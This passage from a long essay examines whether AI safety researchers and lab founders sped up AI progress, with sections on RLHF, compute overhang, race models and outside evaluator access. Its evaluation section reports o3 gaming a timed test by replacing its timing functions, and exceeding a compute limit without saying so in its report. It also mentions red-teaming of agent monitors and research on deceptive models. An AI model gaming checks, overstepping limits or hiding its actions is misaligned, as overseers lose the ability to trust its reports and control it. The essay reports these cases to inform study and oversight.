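| Habryka, in the comments | Extra investment because of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| A commenter on *What just happened?* | Everything the AI safety community did | 2–4 years at most |

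These figures are guesses, and Christiano called his own a wild one. His is low because he believed others would soon have done the same work. He argued that Schulman would have built ChatGPT or something equally good without Christiano. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

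Habryka also remembered people defending RLHF, before ChatGPT, on the grounds that it might well not happen without them. If he is right, they cannot claim credit for the benefits and also dismiss the costs as inevitable. Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF, and that doing it early was valuable because researchers could then start on the next problem. That position is consistent, but he conceded that the next methods had not worked well on models of GPT-3's size. They turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so the researchers could have waited.

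Christiano thought there was a stronger case against the safety-minded people who helped train large language models than against those who developed RLHF, and the evidence supports him. Many groups could have discovered RLHF with few resources once they had a good model and unhappy users, whereas GPT-3 required somebody to commit an extraordinary amount of computing power to an idea that many experts doubted.

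Hao goes further, arguing that only OpenAI could have started the rush to such large models. Ngo thinks she underrates the falling price of computing power, which would soon have put them within other companies' reach. If he is right, the push for GPT-3 cannot have made such models arrive decades earlier, but it could have made them arrive a year or more earlier. Amodei shares responsibility for that speedup with the colleagues who wanted GPT-3 for other reasons.

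There is a little evidence on whether withholding a discovery slows AI progress. Language models reason better when they write out the intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. A pseudonymous researcher called Janus knew this more than a year before the technique became common but did not publicise it widely, apparently for fear of speeding up AI. The OpenAI researcher who had criticised WebGPT says he urged EleutherAI, an open research group, to keep quiet about it too. Others found the technique anyway, and he is not sure the silence made any difference.

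### Does going faster now mean going slower later?

Christiano also argued that earlier progress reduces the overhang, the unused potential for progress that somebody could release suddenly. This would make even a large speed-up easier to accept. If researchers had avoided RLHF, he wrote, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then changed course more abruptly. If researchers had slowed the growth in spending, it would have grown faster later from a lower level. He would much rather have the decisive training run cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since a company that already spends $10 billion has less room for a sudden increase.

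He also expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are nearly dangerous. He values a month at that stage more than a month several years earlier, so he would accept dangerous systems arriving sooner if the last stage of development before them were slower.

An example with invented numbers shows how much more that month has to be worth. Suppose dangerous AI requires 64 times the computing power of the largest training run so far. Once a boom begins, spending on the largest run doubles every year, and chips deliver twice as much computing power per dollar every two years. The largest run's computing power then doubles one and a half times a year. Since 64 is six doublings, dangerous AI arrives four years after the boom begins.

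Now suppose everybody waits four years before starting. Chips are four times as good by then, so only four doublings remain, and the boom takes two years and eight months. Dangerous AI arrives two years and eight months later than it would have, but researchers have 16 fewer months to study the systems leading up to it. Waiting is the worse choice only if a year of safety work during the boom is worth more than three years of work before it. If chips improve only half as fast during the wait, because nobody is buying them for AI, a year of work during the boom has to be worth more than six years of work before it for waiting to be worse.

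The argument therefore holds only if some resource accumulates whether or not AI advances, as cheaper chips might, and using up that resource does not attract more of it. Something else must also still be scarce when AI becomes dangerous, or progress will be fast then anyway.

Spending since 2023 does not fit this argument well. ChatGPT used up some of the overhang of 2022, but its success then led companies to buy far more hardware. According to figures Ngo cites, AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the world invests in oil and gas production.

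A defender can reply that the boom was coming anyway and would have been steeper if it had started later. Spending figures can't disprove this because they don't show what would have happened without ChatGPT. But chip production is hard to expand quickly, however much money investors offer, which would have limited a later boom too. One participant in the discussion, who used to find the hardware argument extremely convincing, now thinks four more years of improving chips would not have made progress much faster.

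The overhang argument is also weaker if AI systems will soon do AI research themselves. Ngo says many safety researchers, including Christiano, take seriously the idea that such systems could improve very fast on existing chips. In that case hardware might not slow them down much, and the chips companies have bought since 2023 would speed them up. A commenter defending the argument replied that self-improvement would still be slower on today's chips than on the larger stock available later. This is true if the stock would have grown without the boom, which is doubtful. Another commenter thought the efforts to use up the overhang had come at about the worst possible time, because AI may begin to improve itself just as hardware spending is rising fastest.

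More broadly, Ngo complains that people applied the overhang argument to whatever they wanted to speed up. Safety researchers used it to defend better algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of what AI could do. Speeding up all of these would leave almost nothing to slow progress later. Ngo remembers Altman telling him in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang in computing power. Altman later planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang.

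Samuel Marks, an Anthropic safety researcher, defends much of the early alignment work but told Ngo that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. It was reasonable in 2017 to worry that cheap chips would pile up unused, but that worry is a much weaker defence of what followed, because the products that were supposed to use up the surplus paid for a far larger one.

### Did the benefits outweigh the speed-up?

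Even if safety researchers' work did speed up AI, the benefits could have outweighed the harms. Ngo himself says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he does not trust anyone to work out consequences on that scale. He is confident only that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended should not have great power.

RLHF gave alignment research a starting point. Marks argues that researchers have to try the simple method before a complicated one. If debate had seemed to work in 2017, nobody could have told whether the debating or the human ratings had improved the model. RLHF also gave researchers a realistic method whose flaws they could study. For example, Evan Hubinger's experiment on models deliberately trained to deceive tested safety training that companies used.

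Marks also thinks the situation could be much worse. Today's AI systems could cause serious harm but mostly don't. They write out much of their reasoning in readable language, and they can help with tasks whose answers are hard to check, including some safety research. He attributes much of this to companies having built them from language models instead of training agents from scratch by trial and error, as DeepMind had hoped to do.

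Ngo accepts that many things have gone better than expected, but thinks most of them were due to luck. He also doubts the sincerity of people who said they favoured language models because they feared reinforcement learning, since they later used reinforcement learning to train those models.

Christiano most wanted RLHF to lead to methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot judge alone, but this benefit has been the slowest to arrive. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research of that kind, and neither made much progress. Anthropic has replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from other AI systems. This saves labour, but Ngo fears the company can no longer reliably tell whether its models are deceiving it.

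Irving has since moved to the UK's AI Security Institute. In a post explaining why, he wrote that technical safety work in the companies "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He had hoped the safety benefits would outweigh the harm from faster progress, and he thinks the arguments for this are correct in many cases, but he found them uneasy to live with day to day.

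Raemon, the forum writer who wanted 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, distinguishes such cases by whether companies would eventually fix the problem themselves. Companies will pay to fix a problem once it loses them customers or frightens politicians. A safety researcher who fixes it a few years early helps them move faster and has less time for dangers they would ignore. By this reasoning, making chatbots pleasant was a poor use of people who understood the risk from AGI.

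Marks argues that the problems are not so separate, because many of the visible faults in AI products are failures of alignment, and progress on the deeper problems will probably make products better too. If he is right, researchers could have avoided helping the companies only by avoiding useful alignment research. Which of them is right depends on whether the methods that make today's models behave well will still work on systems whose answers people cannot check, and nobody has yet been able to test that.

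## Did founding each new company intensify the race?

OpenAI's founders did not trust Google to build AGI, and Anthropic's founders did not trust OpenAI. Both groups feared a reckless race, and each added a competitor to it. The complaint that they intensified the race differs from the one about RLHF and scaling because a better training method improves a company's own models, while a new rival can also make every other company hurry.

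### A chain of founders

Around 2015, Google's Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. Musk later testified that this helped motivate him to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026).

Distrust kept leading people to found new companies. Musk fell out with OpenAI and started xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. By then, counting DeepMind, people who said they feared a badly run AGI project had started five companies to build AGI or superintelligence.

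In 2022, Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that people worried about AI safety kept founding the leading AI companies and leading the investment in them. He compared this to a world where oil executives and environmentalists went to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg got bored of protesting and became a coal baron. He guessed that DeepMind's founders had hoped to gather the best researchers in one place, under careful leaders who could take their time checking everything. He argued that OpenAI's founders could not say they were avoiding a race, since "their creation probably started a race" against DeepMind.

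Alexander admitted that he still didn't understand what OpenAI's founders were thinking. Altman had argued that AGI could help protect humanity from dangers such as asteroids. Alexander replied by citing the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated the risk of extinction from an asteroid at 0.0001 per cent per century and the risk from building AI too fast at 10 per cent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was much harsher, writing on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had wrecked a "nascent spirit of cooperation" and that nothing else the people involved had ever done mattered by comparison. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a forum discussion of his remarks, some participants asked what cooperation he meant. One participant replied that slowing down near AGI would be vital, and that two leading laboratories are much harder to coordinate than one. This participant also blamed OpenAI for making its scaling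 results public, which gave other companies a reason to start, but thought it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind.

Oliver Habryka extended the charge to all three companies. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), he said he would feel better about a world without any of them, though he was quite uncertain. He also feared that if Anthropic's leaders proved untrustworthy, the community had merely added another player to an arms race. The economist Tyler Cowen, who quoted him, viewed the same history more favourably and thought the movement's influence deserved respect.

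Karen Hao doubts that the founders' motives were ever mainly about safety. She told Big Think that Musk and Altman were unhappy that Google dominated AI, wanted to dominate it themselves, and came up with a really good story about why this was morally right. She said that the people who feared AI had tried to slow it down and "somehow managed to do exactly the opposite". Alexander and Habryka mostly describe sincere people who made a mistake. The founders' emails give some support to both accounts, since they show both fear of AGI and a wish to beat Google to it.

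### Why one more competitor can raise the danger

Two years before OpenAI existed, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how the number of competitors might affect the risk of disaster. They imagined several teams trying to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ. It then chooses its precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
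- A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, because being careful costs time. The team with the highest score finishes first.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team counts its own safe success as worth 1, a disaster as 0, and a rival's safe success as 1 − e. The number e is the teams' enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

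Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to the team. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous when it would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time with n equal teams. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so that s × e/µ = 1/n. Precautions therefore settle at µ/(e × n), and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n.

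An extra team makes the risk worse because each team expects to win less often, and so has less to lose from making its own AI more dangerous. The gain from getting ahead stays the same. With µ set to 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Number of teams | Enmity 1, nobody knows any team's capability | Enmity 0.5, nobody knows any team's capability | Enmity 1, everybody knows every team's capability |
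|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 80% |

Enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams. Three teams at half enmity run a lower risk than two at full enmity, so a new company could reduce the danger if it made all the companies less hostile to each other. Most of the companies in this history began with a falling-out, and the hostility has not always faded. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, Dario Amodei compared the legal battle between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies. Someone who thinks this way about a competitor has a strong reason not to let it finish first.

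The least expected result, in the last column of the table, is that teams take more risks when they know how capable everyone is, because the leader cuts its precautions whenever the runner-up is close. AI companies now publish test scores with nearly every new model. One participant in the OpenAI discussion argued that openness should have the opposite effect, because a company that knows its rivals always publish can pause to work on alignment and then catch up within weeks or months. The participant pointed to the inspections that helped America and Russia reduce their nuclear weapons. But those inspections checked compliance with an agreement, and the teams that Armstrong and colleagues imagined had no agreement.

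As an exception to the rule about numbers, another team can make things safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking. With µ at 3 and enmity at 0.5, a third team reduces the risk from 8.3 to 7.4 per cent. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

These calculations show how a new company could do harm, but they can't be used to estimate how much harm OpenAI or Anthropic did. They assume one decisive prize and no government. They also assume identical teams, whereas the founders of both companies thought their own teams would be more careful than the others.

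### Would large language models have come anyway?

Defenders of the founders have a good case that somebody would have built large language models without the founders. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design these models depend on. Google also had the chips and the money, and computing power was getting cheaper every year. A former Google engineer interviewed for a study of the subject said somebody would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale, but that she couldn't guess when.

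The critics' concern is timing. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traced how nine large language models, including GPT-3, came about. DeepMind had a better model seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, while Meta took 23 months to release an equally good one that outside researchers could download. The study estimated that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than trends in computing power had suggested, with a 90 per cent range of 5 to 17 months. Its best guess was that GPT-3's release sped up work on larger language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of 1 to 18. Geoffrey Irving told the study's researcher that GPT-3 had added to the push for bigger models at DeepMind.

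These estimates make it unlikely that OpenAI changed nothing or that it brought large language models forward by decades. They may understate the effect of founding OpenAI, because they cover only the release of GPT-3. Without OpenAI there would have been no GPT-1 or GPT-2 either, and DeepMind might have taken longer to become interested in language.

In the 2026 essay *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj accepts that nobody knows what would have happened without the new companies, but doubts that anyone else wanted to spend millions of dollars on training language models. The essay compares the founders with Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised in the 1930s that a chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard urged his colleagues to keep quiet, and pressed the American government to build a bomb only when he believed Germany was building one.

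That comparison is even less flattering than the essay suggests, because Germany never came close to a bomb. OpenAI's founders were similarly afraid that DeepMind would soon reach AGI, at a time when DeepMind was training agents to play games and move around virtual worlds. When Irving moved there from OpenAI in 2019, he had to warn his new colleagues that they were falling behind. "A race for supremacy had begun without DeepMind even realizing it," writes Sebastian Mallaby, in a passage quoted in *What just happened?*

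DeepMind might eventually have begun to race even without OpenAI. It was an AGI company with a very rich owner, and its leaders would eventually have noticed that larger language models kept improving. But when OpenAI was founded in 2015, there was no race between several companies for it to join. Its founders were challenging a single leader, DeepMind, which did not yet know that it needed to race.

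The forum essay *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* defends the founders with a story about a world in which nobody ever worried about AGI. In that world, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist, and Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories quietly develop language models as a dull, profitable part of their cloud businesses. Investment starts later and models stay small for years. Then somebody notices that bigger models work better, and by 2027 companies are spending billions of dollars on them, with better chips than anyone had in 2024. Progress is then much faster, and nobody has prepared for it. The models become superhuman and badly misaligned while the public thinks AI has stopped improving.

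The story is useful because it makes the defenders' alternative specific, though it ends with the reminder that "none of this is evidence". It accepts that the companies made progress start sooner. Its explosive ending depends partly on an event unrelated to the AI safety community: ASML, a European chip-equipment maker, licenses its technology to other firms during the pandemic, which would have made advanced chips far easier to produce. If the chips had stayed scarce, the later boom would have been slower.

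The story also removes too much, because it takes away Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's warnings along with the companies, so nobody in it is ready. The decision to found the companies is better judged against a world without OpenAI and Anthropic but with the same worried people, working at universities, in government, at Google or on campaigns. That world might also have gone badly, but its people would have had the warnings and some extra time.

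### The rush after ChatGPT

By the autumn of 2022, several companies had chatbots that they had not released to the public. Google had LaMDA, which it had shown the year before, DeepMind had Sparrow, and Anthropic had Claude. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

The New York Times reported in December that Google's managers had responded by declaring a "code red". In January it reported that Google intended to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, and wanted the staff who reviewed products for fairness and ethics to approve them faster. Ten years earlier, Armstrong and colleagues had described a similar situation, in which a team takes fewer precautions because a rival may get ahead. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella,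 told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

Investors hurried too. In January Microsoft agreed to invest billions of dollars more in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day when an advertisement for Bard turned out to contain a factual mistake. The loss showed its managers that shareholders were worried about Google falling behind. Later that year Google and Amazon committed billions of dollars to Anthropic, so the rush that OpenAI had started helped to finance a company whose founders had left OpenAI over safety.

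Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's existence also helped to start the rush. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, The Atlantic, 2023) reported that OpenAI's leaders decided to release ChatGPT quickly after rumours spread among the staff that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Anthropic was holding Claude back at the time, but OpenAI didn't know how long that would last. This report is the most direct evidence that one safety-minded company made another hurry. The effect may have been small, because OpenAI was already preparing to release GPT-4 early in 2023, and that release might have set off much the same rush a few months later.

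Google's restraint was also unlikely to last. Two of the engineers behind its chatbot research left in 2021, frustrated that the company would not release what they had built. They founded Character.AI, which opened a chatbot to the public two months before ChatGPT appeared. Safety was only one of Google's reasons for waiting, as it was also protecting its reputation and its search business. Some company would probably have released a popular chatbot within a few years. The critics have a stronger case that OpenAI determined when this happened, and that the other companies then became less cautious.

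*My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) defends OpenAI on different grounds. It argues that OpenAI's products were useful enough to impress people and bad enough to worry them, which let the public discuss AI in concrete terms. This was a real benefit, since politicians and journalists paid far more attention to the risk from AGI in 2023 than they had in the previous ten years. But if somebody else would soon have released a popular chatbot anyway, the public would have started paying attention anyway. A defender who credits OpenAI with that attention should therefore also blame it for intensifying the race.

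### Would somebody else have taken their place?

OpenAI would probably have found other money if the AI safety community had refused to fund it. Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was more than thirty times as large as Open Philanthropy's grant. This is a fair defence of the funders, but it does little to defend the founders, since Microsoft could invest in OpenAI only because they had started it. The founders didn't think they were easy to replace, either. R&D World recounts that Musk recruited Sutskever from Google himself and called him "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful". If he was right that OpenAI depended on hiring one particular researcher, its success was not inevitable.

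In a stronger version of the argument, Anthropic's defenders say that the number of frontier companies depends on the available money and computing power, so a less careful company would be in Anthropic's place if Anthropic had never existed. Amazon wanted a strong AI partner and might well have backed another company. Anthropic's founders would also have kept working somewhere, perhaps at OpenAI.

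The number of frontier AI companies has not been fixed. Musk started xAI even though OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic were already in the race. It seems that a new company can join if it has a famous founder and a few billion dollars. This makes it more likely that Anthropic, for at least part of its history, was an additional competitor rather than a replacement for another company.

Alexander blamed OpenAI for the race, but he argued in 2022 that the community shouldn't turn against the companies it had helped to create. He thought a shaming campaign would do the most damage to the companies that could be shamed, which he then thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less. Using invented dates, he asked whether people would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in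 2048. He conceded that the true gap might be thirty years, long enough for alignment research to be transformed.

His argument is about whether to slow down a careful company that is already ahead, and it doesn't justify starting a new company. DeepMind was the leader when OpenAI's founders entered the race in 2015, and one of DeepMind's founders had feared AGI for longer than they had. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 intending to compete with it. Neither group took the lead away from someone like Mark Zuckerberg, who had called warnings about extinction irresponsible.

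The founders of the later companies can fairly reply that Google owned DeepMind. Even as the sole leader, DeepMind could have stopped to check its work only if Google allowed it, and DeepMind's founders never obtained the power to insist. Coordination would have been easier with one leader, but that leader would have answered to shareholders.

The other usual reason for hurrying is to stay ahead of China. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* appeared after a Chinese laboratory released an open-source model that reportedly came close to matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and was much cheaper to use. The essay suggests that Americans who scaled up language models to stay ahead of China may instead have started a race with it. Chinese companies had their own reasons to build such models, so the release doesn't prove this, but it does suggest that any lead gained by hurrying has been short.

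Richard Ngo thinks "someone else would do it" was an especially poor excuse in this community. In *What just happened?* he points out that the people most likely to build a product like ChatGPT if OpenAI hadn't were also researchers who said they were working on alignment, and that they were telling themselves the same thing. Each could treat the others' work as inevitable, although together they could have decided to wait. Ngo calls this a "colossal coordination failure". He adds that Amodei helped create the race while working for OpenAI, and now presents Anthropic as part of the solution to it.

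Ngo suggests people decide as if they were choosing for everyone in a similar position. He compares people who join the race to improve it with an investor who thinks stocks are in a bubble but plans to buy now and sell just before it bursts. The plan can work for someone with perfect timing, but usually the investor misjudges what everyone else will do, and the extra money makes the bubble bigger.

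### A break-even calculation

A calculation with invented numbers helps show where the disagreement is. Suppose a safety-minded company has a 20 per cent chance (q) of being the one whose decisions settle how AGI turns out. Suppose also that catastrophe is 10 percentage points (r) less likely if that company decides than if a rival does. The company then lowers the overall risk by q × r = 0.2 × 0.10, or 2 percentage points.

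The new company's arrival also makes everyone hurry, which raises the risk by some amount a. The company does more good than harm only if q × r is larger than a. If a is 1 point, founding it was a good idea. If a is 3 points, the world would have been safer without it, even if the company is better than its rivals and everything its founders say about it is true.

Defenders mostly argue that a is close to zero because the race would have happened anyway, or below zero if the company persuades its rivals or governments to be more careful. Critics think a is large, and many also doubt r because a company under the same commercial pressure as its rivals may end up behaving much like them.

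The three numbers also depend on each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ at 1, two teams might each be taking half of all possible precautions when a third joins and takes every precaution. The third team will win only about 4 per cent of the time, because it starts so far behind. If either rival wins, the risk is 50 per cent, so the careful team lowers the overall risk by about 2 percentage points. If the two rivals respond to the new competitor by cutting their precautions by 2 points, they cancel the benefit. The careful team can win more often by being less careful, but then r shrinks, and its rivals have more reason to hurry.

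Several groups of founders can also make the same calculation and all be too optimistic. Suppose the founders of three companies each believe they have a 50 per cent chance of deciding the outcome, with r at 10 points and a at 3. Each group expects to lower the risk by 2 points. But those chances add up to 150 per cent, so the three groups can't all be right. If each really has a 20 per cent chance, together they lower the risk by 6 points and raise it by 9, a net increase of 3 points.

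The missing numbers are not in the historical record. Nobody has built AGI yet, so nobody knows which company will decide the outcome. One can compare how carefully the companies behave, but not how likely each is to cause a catastrophe. To measure how much a company sped up its rivals, one would need to see the same years without it. Even a reliable estimate that OpenAI sped up its rivals by six months would not be enough, because people disagree about how much safety work those six months would have allowed.

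A second company changes a race more than a fifth one does. OpenAI's founders challenged a leader that was in no hurry, while Anthropic's founders entered the race after GPT-3, when Google and DeepMind were already starting to respond. The charge of intensifying the race is therefore stronger against the founding of OpenAI than against the founding of Anthropic, though several of Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3.

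## Which changes in company conduct can be credited to insiders?

A company founded by people worried about AI can make up for speeding up the race only if it behaves better than its rivals or gets them to behave better. The frontier companies have made changes the AI safety community asked for. They published rules for dangerous models and let outsiders test their models, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. Whether insiders deserve credit for any of this depends on whether a company changed a decision, gave something up and kept to the change, and on whether outside pressure explains the change better.

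### Rules for dangerous models

Of the changes considered here, insiders deserve the most credit for Anthropic's decision to publish its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. No law required it. Members of the AI safety community inside the company had the power to adopt such a policy, while others were developing the idea outside it. That same month, METR described the basic parts of such a policy and explained why it found them promising. METR was then called ARC Evals and was still part of the Alignment Research Center run by Paul Christiano, who was also a trustee of Anthropic.

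OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks Anthropic's practices spread. He writes that many recruits join because Anthropic is known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have mentioned the practice, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it.

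This could well work, because the companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name a company that changed its mind this way, and his case for running a frontier company depends heavily on the effect being strong. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice because it is the right thing to say, which would mislead the rival about how much the practice matters.

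OpenAI and DeepMind had reasons besides Anthropic's example to write frameworks. Both employed safety researchers who wanted such rules, and the British government had asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The public record doesn't show which of the three influences mattered most.

Governments were more clearly responsible for the safety frameworks that followed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published frameworks after the international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine companies' policies, including those of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. The community had few people in senior positions at most of these companies, so promises to governments explain their frameworks better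 than persuasion by colleagues does. Insiders may still have had an indirect effect, since Transformer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute hired technical experts from the leading laboratories.

California then turned the practice into law. SB 53, which Anthropic supported and Governor Newsom signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. In remarks quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei said that transparency laws are the right place to start because they try to make "every frontier AI company" do what some already do. Legislators chose to pass the law, but insiders supplied the model for it, and legislators find it much easier to require a document that several companies already publish.

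A law built on existing practice also tends to require little more than the companies were already doing. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as proof that the company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which nothing in the law prevented.

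A framework requires little of a company until a model reaches one of its thresholds, and the company itself decides when that has happened. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

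Before 2023 there would have been no threshold to argue about, and outsiders can now hold a company to its own words.

### Letting outsiders look

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, released in 2023. At first outsiders usually got a few weeks with a nearly finished model. METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*, METR caught the model cheating in 1 to 2 per cent of test cases. In a timed task, o3 replaced the functions that measured its speed, so its program appeared to run extremely fast.

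OpenAI also commissioned a test from Apollo Research, a group that looks for deception in AI models. Apollo gave o3 a limit of 100 units of computing power for an urgent job. The model allotted 500 units to one process and did not mention the change in its report. As far as is publicly known, neither group's findings delayed the release.

Anthropic began to give METR more than access to its models. For a review in October 2025, it provided internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. In March 2026 a METR researcher finished three weeks of trying to defeat the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says his brief was to imagine he was "an evil Claude". He found several new weaknesses in the monitoring systems.

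That exercise contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. They kept the right to approve which non-public information METR could disclose.

All of this happened before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so it cannot have been a response to that attack. Government interest explains part of it. Anthropic had already given American and British government testers access to its systems at various stages of development, and under the European Union's code of practice, companies are expected to give outside evaluators appropriate access, which the code does not define. But no government required Anthropic to let a small nonprofit interview its staff.

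METR is hard to classify as an insider or an outsider. It isn't part of any AI company, but it grew out of the same community as many of the people who let it in, and it needs their permission to see anything. Insiders and friendly outsiders started this change together. Until the autumn of 2026, it placed little burden on the companies beyond staff time and some embarrassment.

### Employee-like access

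On 12 September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much more access. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of them ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Altman called this a great idea the same day and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026).

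The companies then began negotiating over what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control, according to Reuters' sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work, and another would have barred anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at a second.

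Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* says that more than 200 researchers had by then signed an open letter asking for fully independent audits and protection from retaliation. It also says that OpenAI had changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack, though the researchers insisted that their main conclusions had survived.

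Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October, and a week later it announced terms close to what Amodei had promised. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment. The researchers still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

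Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work full time inside the largest banks. But bank examiners answer to the state, and banks can't choose their examiners. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably decline to renew the invitation.

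Redactions can also make a published assessment very hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details would have shown other companies how to go faster.

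His argument is reasonable, since the report was about what speeds up AI research, but it also applies to almost everything an evaluator would most want to publish about that danger. The assessment began before the September promise, under older terms that let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't public. METR's first reports under the October terms will show whether the narrower categories make much difference.

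### What OpenAI signed

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, which it calls embedded assessors. Mowshowitz sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and test whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. A wider test of OpenAI's monitoring is still under negotiation.
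- Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly once considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

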